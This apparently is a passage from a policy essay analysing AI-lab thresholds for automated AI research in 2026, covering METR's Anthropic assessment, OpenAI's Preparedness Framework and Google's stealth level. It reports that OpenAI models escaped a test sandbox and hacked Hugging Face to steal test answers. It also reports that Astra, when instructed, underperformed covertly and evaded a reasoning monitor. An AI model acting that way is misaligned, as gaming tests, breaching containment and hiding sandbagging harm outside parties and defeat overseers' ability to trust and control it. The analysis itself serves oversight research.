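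The rate of progress is the slope of the best models' scores over time. METR estimated that the slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier slope, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent slope as 29 points a year, which would put the earlier one at about 15.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not doubts about the scale itself. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not whether ten points near the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points lower down. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning that models score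 so close to the maximum that further improvement barely raises their scores.

The estimate also depends on the choice of models, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

By contrast, adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to 1.9, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared, with the same rate of progress before and after. The internal models make that reading harder to defend, but there may have been both a jump and a lasting acceleration. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63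 times the old one also fit the data quite well. In that case, part of the year's gain came from a single step, and the continuing acceleration is well below 2.

Faster progress also doesn't have to come from automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like this can speed up progress whether or not AI helped to find it.

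#### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% by its subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to write, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

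The interviews mostly described AI helping people do research. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers reported "signs of life" that it might soon do so.

The 80% estimate affects how close Anthropic was to its threshold. If the rate of progress rose from 15 index points a year to 29, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be gaining about 18 points a year without AI. Doubling that rate would give 36 points a year, whereas the observed 29 is only 1.6 times as fast. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, the policy's other comparison, with the fastest extended rate from before AI contributed much, would also give a lower factor. On the published central figures, Anthropic was close to the threshold in October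 but had not clearly reached it, though the uncertainty is too wide to rule out either possibility.

#### The redactions

Outsiders cannot check most of the case, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers accelerate. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models.

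METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Even the full data might not have settled the matter, since METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

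The secrecy is justified because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would itself speed up AI research. But the secrecy also leaves outsiders with the least evidence on the threshold's third condition, that the trend should seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He suggests that Congress should obtain the full version.

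METR also disclosed two facts that bear on its independence. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

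Ajeya Cotra also works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Each of the three steps in her argument increases the required speedup.

The first step is that researchers improve only the software. Overall progress also depends on training compute, which AI has not made grow faster. For the overall pace to double, software has to double its own growth and also make up for compute, which keeps its old pace. Software progress must therefore accelerate by a factor of

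2 + *c*/*s*,

where *c* and *s* are the baseline yearly growth of compute and of software on a log scale, on which equal multiplications count as equal steps. When the two are equal, as in Anthropic's example of 3-fold growth in each, the factor is 3. Anthropic's 2024 growth estimates give a factor of 2.7, or 3.4 without the informal estimate for techniques applied after the main training. The factor would also be about 3.4 if both had been growing 3-fold and growth in compute then slowed to 2-fold. Cotra puts the factor at about 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to between 2 and 3 because AI may have caused only part of the speedup.

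Her next step concerns experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and AI does not give them more chips to test them on. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so research output rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the rate of software progress then takes nine times as much effective labour. If labour matters more than experiment compute, the required uplift falls, and if it matters less, the uplift rises:

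| Acceleration in software progress | Labour exponent 0.4 | Labour exponent 0.5 | Labour exponent 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 | 9.9 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 9 | 7.4 |

The right-hand column uses Greenblatt's exponent. It also shows why Kwa needed an uplift of only 3.5 for a doubling. He was calculating the uplift needed to double research output, and did not count the part of overall progress that comes from more training compute.

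The same correction removes most of the apparent conflict in Anthropic's spring figures. If the staff's estimate of a fourfold uplift was right, research output rose by a factor of 2.1. If compute and software contributed equally, overall progress would have been about 1.6 times as fast, since half of it had not accelerated. Kwa's estimate of 2.8, based on code output, would give about 1.4. Both results are below METR's central figure for the year to October, so either the uplift grew substantially after the spring or other factors contributed more of the acceleration.

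In a Cobb-Douglas function, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute, which may be too generous an assumption. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 1 in such a function. If it were 0.5 and the two inputs had equal weight, even unlimited labour could only double research output with a fixed stock of chips. Software progress then could not triple, and AI labour alone could not double the overall pace. On this view, the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration would have to be a one-off discovery, a better use of chips or an error in the index. Cotra's calculation starts from the doubling and works backwards, so it cannot be used to decide between these possibilities.

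The last step in her argument is that ideas get harder to find. Before AI contributed much, growth in staff and compute roughly made up for this. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Suppose research needs 30% more input for each baseline year of software progress. After six months at triple speed, software has advanced by one and a half baseline years, but normal growth in staff and compute has made up for only half a year of that. Research input must be 1.3 times as large to make up for the remaining year. If experiment compute stays on its old path, the whole increase must come from labour, which has to grow by a factor of 1.3 × 1.3, or about 1.7. The required uplift therefore rises from 9 to about 15. If the initial acceleration is 2.5 instead of 3, it rises from about 6 to 9.

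Cotra's own estimate of the uplift is about tenfold, which she considers very uncertain. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. That is more useful than having ten times as many colleagues, because more colleagues would need to coordinate.

Cotra notes that her estimate agrees surprisingly well with informal polls in October, in which Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. The agreement adds little support for her estimate, because staff answered with emoji reactions on the company's chat system, METR treated the result as very loose evidence, and Cotra's method can give anything from 4 to 15 depending on the assumptions. Feeling faster at one's own tasks is also different from contributing more to a model, as METR's earlier surveys had suggested.

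The calculation does show that the threshold is higher than "twice as fast" suggests. Unless labour matters far more than experiment compute, Anthropic's researchers would have to work several times as effectively as they did without AI before the overall pace doubled.

Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that better models will raise researcher uplift faster than good ideas run out, and the public data cover too short a period to test this. However, forecasters have been too cautious before. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

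### The November filing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during these months, and US law requires a company doing so to tell investors about its main risks in a prospectus. Zinner compared three versions of the passage on automated research. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment three days later.

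In another amendment, filed on 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

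A day earlier, Anthropic had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, it said it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to being able to replace the company's research staff.

The statements are compatible because the system card is about one model, while the filing is about the pace at which the company improves its models. Anthropic's policy counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one that it observes, and Anthropic could expect its next models to complete the doubling even if Mythos 5.2 had not.

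Allowing a decision based on expectations makes sense because much of the evidence, as Anthropic acknowledged in the filing, "is derived from lagging indicators". If Anthropic waited for a clear trend in finished models, it would be making a safety decision about research that was already over. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a benchmark score. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when, and the material it had removed from METR's assessment included forecasts for future models. Anthropic has little obvious reason to exaggerate a risk in a document meant for investors, although a company about to sell shares may benefit if its technology seems to be advancing quickly.

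The distinction between a model and a pace matters because, if Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, the determination of 10 November did not by itself trigger the policy's firmer duties on outside review and delay for any released model.

In the filing, Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and that further reports would follow. It also warned investors that as Claude took on more of its work, Anthropic might lose track of some processes, which could then become difficult for any group of people to understand and control. Its policy addresses that danger with a plan to log all critical AI development work.

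On 30 November, Amodei announced a voluntary pause in general releases, which was a more visible step. The pause delays the public's access to new models but does not by itself stop Anthropic from using them in its own research, where any further acceleration would come from.

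## OpenAI's self-improvement threshold and its 2026 cyber incident

OpenAI has promised to halt development at the top level of its self-improvement category, with a narrow exception if competitors are acting recklessly. As written, this promise is firmer than Anthropic's on automated research, but it takes effect at a much higher threshold, a fivefold pace of progress sustained for months. By November 2026, one released OpenAI model had reached the category's lower level. Four months earlier, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, which fell under OpenAI's cybersecurity category rather than self-improvement.

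### What the Preparedness Framework requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of AI ability, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at Critical creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

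In self-improvement, a model is High if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research ...", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It is Critical if it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". Either of two indicators is enough for Critical:

- The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
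- The lagging indicator is a model that causes "a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its reasoning model o1 to its successor, o3, which would be sped up to four weeks. This implies that a generation takes about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

For a model at High in self-improvement, OpenAI only has to meet its High standard of security. A model at High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against misuse before release and against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI treats High self-improvement mainly as a time to prepare, when it should already have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical.

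At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 version, noted that the company had not yet worked out what those would be. Read literally, this rule could let OpenAI resume development once it had written them down, though another part of the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, advises on whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

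Before 2025, OpenAI grouped self-improvement, self-replication and the ability to act for long periods without direction in a single category called "model autonomy". It then gave self-improvement its own category because a rapid acceleration could be hard to track and its effects hard to reverse. It moved the other two to a list of research topics with no firm thresholds.

### How late the lagging indicator would fire

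*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online post, objects mainly that the lagging indicator fires too late. While OpenAI waits to see whether a fivefold pace will last, every month brings five months of progress at the 2024 pace. The post takes "several months" to mean six, which gives 30 months of progress, and rounds this up to about three years. If OpenAI waited seven months, the total would be

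7 × 5 = 35 months,

which is 28 more than the calendar shows. Measured in model generations, it is seven or eight of them, where the 2024 pace would have produced one or two. Each could help to build the next, and the lagging indicator would not require OpenAI to stop at any of them. A twofold trigger with the same seven-month wait would let through 14 months of progress.

This calculation is generous to OpenAI, as the post acknowledges, because it assumes that the pace jumps straight from normal to fivefold and then stays there. A gradual climb would add to the total. Suppose the pace doubles for six months, is three times normal for the next six, and is five times normal after that:

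| Trigger | Month in which it fires | Progress by then, in months at the 2024 pace |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of a doubling | 0 | 0 |
| Twofold pace for seven months | 7 | 15 |
| Fivefold pace for seven months | 19 | 65 |

In this example, 30 of the 65 months accumulate before the fivefold pace begins. The top row is possible under Anthropic's policy, which accepts a forecast. Whether a company forecasts or waits for proof therefore matters as much as whether it sets the threshold at twofold or fivefold.

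The leading indicator should remove much of the delay. A superhuman research agent would trigger the halt as soon as OpenAI recognised it, before anyone had measured its effect on progress. The post dismisses this indicator as too late, because it is met only once a model can already do AI research better than the best humans. That objection may well be right, but it concerns how capable a model OpenAI is willing to build. It doesn't show that OpenAI would have to wait through the 35 months.

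The leading indicator would probably be met first if OpenAI applied it strictly. By the method that Cotra used for Anthropic, overall progress five times as fast would require software progress nine times as fast, assuming that software and training compute used to contribute equally and that compute growth has not sped up. For software progress to be that fast, AI would have to make researchers 81 times as effective if labour and experiment compute matter equally, or 54 times with Greenblatt's exponent. Even if none of the progress between OpenAI's model generations came from growth in training compute, the multiplier would be between 19 and 25. It is hard to see how AI could make researchers that much more effective without outperforming them at most of their work.

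The one exception is that very many copies of a competent researcher might produce the same uplift even if no single agent were superhuman. Only the lagging indicator would apply in that case.

A more practical weakness is that OpenAI has not said how it would recognise a superhuman research scientist. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on tests for Critical ability in biology and in cybersecurity. For self-improvement, it has a section on tests for High and one on "additional informational assessments", but none on tests for Critical. Without such a test, OpenAI's leaders must judge for themselves whether the indicator has been met.

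The framework requires extra safeguards during development for any model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, a precaution the post leaves out. Work on safeguards could therefore start well before the lagging indicator is met, although the duty to halt applies only at the threshold itself.

### Undefined terms, outside checks and a proposed alternative

The post also argues that nobody could tell whether the lagging indicator had been met. OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement, explained how to judge whether two steps are equivalent, or said how many months count as "several". Existing measurements are too imprecise to make up for these omissions. The post cites Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly training algorithms become more efficient, which has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. With that much uncertainty, according to the post, even a fivefold acceleration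 might go undetected.

The definitions are too vague, but imprecise measurement is a stronger objection to a low threshold than to a high one. The ends of Epoch AI's interval differ by a factor of about three, so a fivefold change has a reasonable chance of standing out, while a twofold change would not. Similarly, METR's estimates for Anthropic left it unclear whether the pace had doubled but made a fivefold pace very unlikely. OpenAI's threshold would be easier to recognise than Anthropic's because it requires a larger change, which is also why it comes later.

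The post's criticism about outside checks is harder to rebut. According to the post, the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, lists outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and deliberate underperformance on tests, but none for self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise describes only OpenAI's own tests of self-improvement. In other areas, the nonprofit SecureBio tested the model's biology capabilities, the security company Irregular tested its hacking ability, and the UK's AI Security Institute studied how easily it might evade monitoring. Under the framework, outside testing depends on OpenAI deciding that a model warrants it and finding a suitable tester.

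OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a plan for four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These assessments are useful, but they do not independently determine whether a model has crossed the self-improvement threshold.

Another clause, which the post calls an escape hatch, allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are meaningful and similar to those in the footnote that Anthropic's policy once contained. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them, and being safer than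 a reckless competitor is a low standard.

The post proposes replacing the lagging indicator with METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. OpenAI would halt when an independent body found that the horizon had passed two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The post calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary. It estimates that if the horizon doubles about every 3.5 months, there would be about two years to prepare.

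The estimate assumes that the doubling time stays the same, but automated research would change it. If the horizon began to double twice as fast, the two years would shrink to one. Testing would also be slow and expensive, because evaluators need many tasks that take people weeks or months, and have to measure how long people take. Still, the proposal would define a level of ability numerically, so OpenAI could act without first observing several months of acceleration. It might work best as a definition of the leading indicator, which does not have one.

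### How OpenAI has rated its models

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, below High in self-improvement. It based the rating on five tests:

- finding the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix;
- writing and speeding up low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware;
- reducing the time it takes to train a small language model on one chip;
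- improving a small open model through further training, with one chip and five hours;
- solving 72 machine-learning problems, mostly of the kind set in public competitions.

OpenAI treats the debugging test as a possible early sign because debugging requires searching through a lot of information but doesn't need new infrastructure. Astra scored 78%, or 32 of 41 bugs, which was clearly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but below the score OpenAI had chosen to indicate High ability. Astra also sped up the training of a small model more than its predecessor did, though OpenAI cautioned that this did not show that Astra could design and run training at the largest scale.

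These tests measure skill at bounded tasks, while the definition of High concerns a model's effect on the whole research staff. A model could solve most of the bugs but save little time if researchers had to check every answer, or it could fail the hardest bugs and still save them a lot of routine work. OpenAI says it bases the rating on a broader judgement as well as the test results.

Astra could also distort the results by deliberately underperforming. In two tests, OpenAI instructed it to do badly and to hide this from a monitor reading its reasoning. On a test of dangerous knowledge, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor caught none on a software-engineering test that OpenAI had previously used to measure self-improvement. Astra was following instructions, and OpenAI did not report that it had held back on its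 real evaluations. But the company concluded that if Astra did try to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), the company meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a rating below High, since an intern is less useful than a strong mid-career engineer. However, the line between the two is a matter of OpenAI's own judgement.

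OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Depending on how good it is, that researcher could meet the leading indicator for Critical, so OpenAI is aiming for something close to the point at which it has promised to halt. OpenAI also said that rapid recursive self-improvement was not necessarily an outcome to pursue, and that going ahead must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices".

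OpenAI first gave a released model a High rating for self-improvement on 17 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not. OpenAI called Astra the first such model that it was "deploying externally", which leaves open whether an internal model had reached High earlier. Mowshowitz praises the company for admitting the result. He thinks its additional monitoring and alignment checks have some value, but does not expect them to be enough "if it mattered most".

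The High self-improvement rating added few obligations. It calls for stronger security, but GPT-6.2 Astra was also rated Critical in cybersecurity, for which OpenAI had already introduced stricter controls.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models escaped an isolated test environment, reached the open internet, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. They reportedly operated on their own for days.

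The models seem to have been trying to score well on the test, and nothing in Nolan's account suggests that they aimed to gain power or stay free. But they escaped containment and attacked an outside company without anyone telling them to, and both abilities would be useful in a takeover.

Several experts told Nolan that the models appeared to have crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model can meet this threshold by finding previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems and building working attacks on them, without human help. Another way is to devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the models met the threshold on a plain reading. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI agreed that they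 seemed to, and asked whether OpenAI disputed it.

Johnson also identified the main reason for doubt, that the flaws the models exploited may not have covered every level of severity. The incident also does not show success against "many" critical systems. The alternative condition fits better, because it requires only one kind of attack, and these models apparently worked out their own route from a much more general task. Whether it applies depends on how novel the strategy was and how well protected the targets were. OpenAI has not defined either term, so the experts' case, though reasonable, was not conclusive.

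OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report once the company finished a review with outside advisers. In August, OpenAI said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. It did not name or rate the unreleased model in that statement.

In February, critics accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misalignment that High requires. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods, and that this model had not demonstrated that ability. After the July incident, Johnson argued that this defence no longer worked because the models involved had plainly acted alone for a long time.

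OpenAI had anticipated this combination in its 2025 framework, which said that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past the barriers and monitors that constrain it, and so undermine the company's ability to manage "all other risks". The framework lists this scenario under High cybersecurity. The self-improvement category includes nothing comparable because it covers how fast new abilities arrive.

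### Astra and the Critical cyber threshold

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on recent evaluations, it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

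OpenAI had already slowed down because of the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models could use tools. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, a substantial amount for a company short of chips.

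OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. OpenAI had already restarted the large training run on 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first saying that it could not rule out the Critical level.

The evidence came largely from OpenAI's own experts, who gave Astra a goal and supervised it but offered no technical guidance. Astra compromised the standard release of a widely used browser after 41 hours and took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. In Irregular's outside tests, Astra solved 86 of the 226 hardest-to-fake challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI therefore gave its model a more serious rating than the outside tests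 alone would have supported, which counts against the suspicion that a company will always rate its own models leniently.

The episode also shows how OpenAI interprets its promise to halt. It stopped the work that fell short of its new controls and let other work on Astra continue. This partial halt may have been sensible, since OpenAI needed some of that work to test the safeguards, but it was narrower than "halt further development" suggests. The company also wrote the new controls while deciding whether they were sufficient. In 2025, it had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but *Path to Astra* still directed readers to the 2025 version, and in August OpenAI had said only that it "will evolve" the document. If a model reaches Critical in self-improvement, the halt may be just as partial, and OpenAI may again be under pressure to resume while it writes the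 standard for ending the halt.

### A warning from outside the self-improvement category

OpenAI's ratings for 2026 put cybersecurity ahead of self-improvement in every case:

| Model | Cybersecurity | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High |

The rating for GPT-5.6 Sol in the right-hand column follows from OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first released model at High. When OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, no released model had reached even the lower self-improvement threshold. The first to reach it did so four months later, eleven weeks after OpenAI had found Astra to be Critical in cybersecurity. A company that relied on the self-improvement category for warnings would have had no reason to slow down in July or August.

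The cybersecurity category did not really give the warning in time. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High before the attack, so it knew that the model was a capable hacker, but the attack happened anyway. The attack itself led OpenAI to pause its training. The finding that a model might be Critical came afterwards and concerned a different model.

The order of the ratings also depends on where OpenAI set its thresholds. A model can demonstrate Critical cybersecurity skill in a laboratory within a few days, but reaching Critical in self-improvement requires fully automating OpenAI's research or speeding it up fivefold for months. Even the High threshold for self-improvement requires an effect across the whole research staff. If OpenAI had set a lower threshold, such as a measurable speedup in its research, a model might have crossed the self-improvement threshold first.

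Automated research may also have helped produce the hacking ability. In its August statement, OpenAI listed "rapid progress in our internal research" among its reasons for strengthening safeguards, and models that write research code might well have contributed to that progress. OpenAI has not published evidence showing how much they contributed. Whatever the cause, a safeguard against a model that can break out of its test environment has to be in place when the model gains that ability, and GPT-6.2 Sol is Critical in cybersecurity but still below High in self-improvement.

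## Thresholds at Google DeepMind and Amazon, and in law

Google groups automated AI research with the ability to get round human oversight, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats them separately. Amazon has a single research threshold, which a model would cross only by replacing researchers entirely. A July 2026 proposal would set a common minimum for all developers, but at a pace of progress well above what METR measured at Anthropic. Legal duties, as OpenAI interprets them, mention self-improvement mainly as one way people might lose control of a model.

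### Google's two research levels

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's Gemini models, has two thresholds for machine learning research. The acceleration level covers a model "used to accelerate AI development, resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". The automation level covers a model that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working on AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

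Google recommends security at level 3 of RAND's scale for models at the acceleration level, because a thief with such a model could reach more powerful models and other dangerous abilities sooner, which could make it harder for society to adapt. It doesn't recommend a higher security level because it expects the speedup to come from models built into research workflows, so the weights alone would be less useful to a thief. That is plausible for now, but a model that can write research software could also help a thief rebuild the missing tools.

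For the automation level, Google recommends level 4 and accepts that this may slow innovation considerably. Anyone with such a model and enough computing power could soon reach abilities far beyond those in the rest of the framework, and Google notes that an AI system might do this too. Google fears a rapidly improving, possibly superhuman system that nobody can effectively defend against.

Neither recommendation is binding. Google can use weaker security if it judges the protection adequate, for instance because other developers protect similar models to the same degree. Poor security would meet that standard if every developer's security were poor. Google also stresses that the whole field must adopt level 4. Anthropic cited the same collective action problem when it loosened its own commitments.

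The automation level doesn't make clear how much a model must be able to do. If "any team" means at least one team, a model that could replace a single specialised group would qualify. If it means every team, the test is close to Anthropic's, which is whether a model could replace its whole research staff. On either reading, Google's threshold is stricter on cost. A model that could do all the researchers' work at three times their cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google's.

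The acceleration level has no number for "substantially" and no dates for "historical". It is also written in the past tense, so a forecast cannot trigger it, whereas a forecast did trigger a threshold at Anthropic. Google partly makes up for this with alert thresholds, which it sets slightly below each level to show that a model might reach that level before the next full assessment.

Google can judge whether a model has reached either level from its own experience as well as from formal tests. With weapons or hacking, evaluators have to allow for outsiders who try harder than they did to draw out a model's abilities. Google doesn't expect any outsider to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so if its own research hasn't sped up, that is fairly good evidence that the model hasn't reached either level. The argument is weaker if the model is deliberately underperforming.

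A model at either level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk of severe harm is acceptable. Google must approve the case before it releases the model or puts it to "high-risk" internal use, and the framework gives automating machine learning research as an example of such use. The levels for weapons and hacking require safeguards of this kind only for external release. Google can continue to train a model at either research level without a safety case if it considers the security adequate. The requirement therefore applies when Google sets the model to work on its successor, which is the step that would close a self-improvement loop.

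However, a model reaches the acceleration level only after people have used it to speed up research, and that use needs a safety case. Unless Google has already prepared one in response to an alert threshold, the safety case comes too late for the acceleration that made it necessary.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", which would put Argon below the acceleration level. It also finds that some components of the research are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Google announced a stronger model on 28 October, and Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, emphasises the model's ability to work on long tasks, an ability that automated research needs.

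In the same month, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both findings may be right, since AI may have changed research more at one company than at the other, and speeding up some parts of research doesn't necessarily speed up the whole. But without a number for "significant", readers can't tell whether Google would have reported an acceleration factor of, for example, 1.5 as no acceleration.

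### Stealth and situational awareness

Until 2026, Google treated misalignment and machine learning research as separate risks. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists machine learning research as one of four main risk domains and describes the approach to misalignment as exploratory. Version 3.1 of the framework merged the two. Google's list of changes gives no reason, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a staff member at the AI policy institute GovAI, presumes it was because the two risks have similar threat models and call for similar safeguards.

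The merger fits the rest of the framework, because Google is concerned that research ability could reduce "society's overall ability to manage AI risks", whether through misaligned systems, misuse or wider social disruption. It is also practical, because a misaligned system could do the most damage from inside the company's own research, where the same monitoring would guard against both problems. The report on Argon goes further, placing its assessments of research ability and of stealth under one heading, "Loss of Control".

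Below the two research levels, version 3.1 adds a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. Google defines situational awareness as the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting where the model is running, and stealth as the ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level when it has enough of both that, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then periodically assesses the risk, including the risk from high-risk internal use. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

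The GovAI post calls this definition notably vague and says it is unclear which evaluations would determine whether a model meets it. It also calls the stealth level arguably the most important of the tracked levels to get right. The criticism is fair, but the words "cannot rule out" at least put the burden of proof on the developer, so a model should count as having reached the stealth level when the evidence is unclear. The acceleration level, by contrast, requires positive evidence of a speedup.

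A more serious weakness is that the stealth level is only a tracked level, a category Google reserves for harm that is "significant" but not "severe" and treats more lightly. A model at the stealth level needs no safety case and has no recommended security level. Google can also accept the risk by judging that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Only the research levels trigger the stronger requirements. Yet a takeover without self-improvement would most likely show up at the stealth level, and the framework no longer has the separate autonomy level it had in 2024.

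### Amazon's threshold and the tests of Nova Premier

Amazon's threshold is closer to Google's automation level than to its acceleration level. A model crosses it only if it could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks, such as by helping people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

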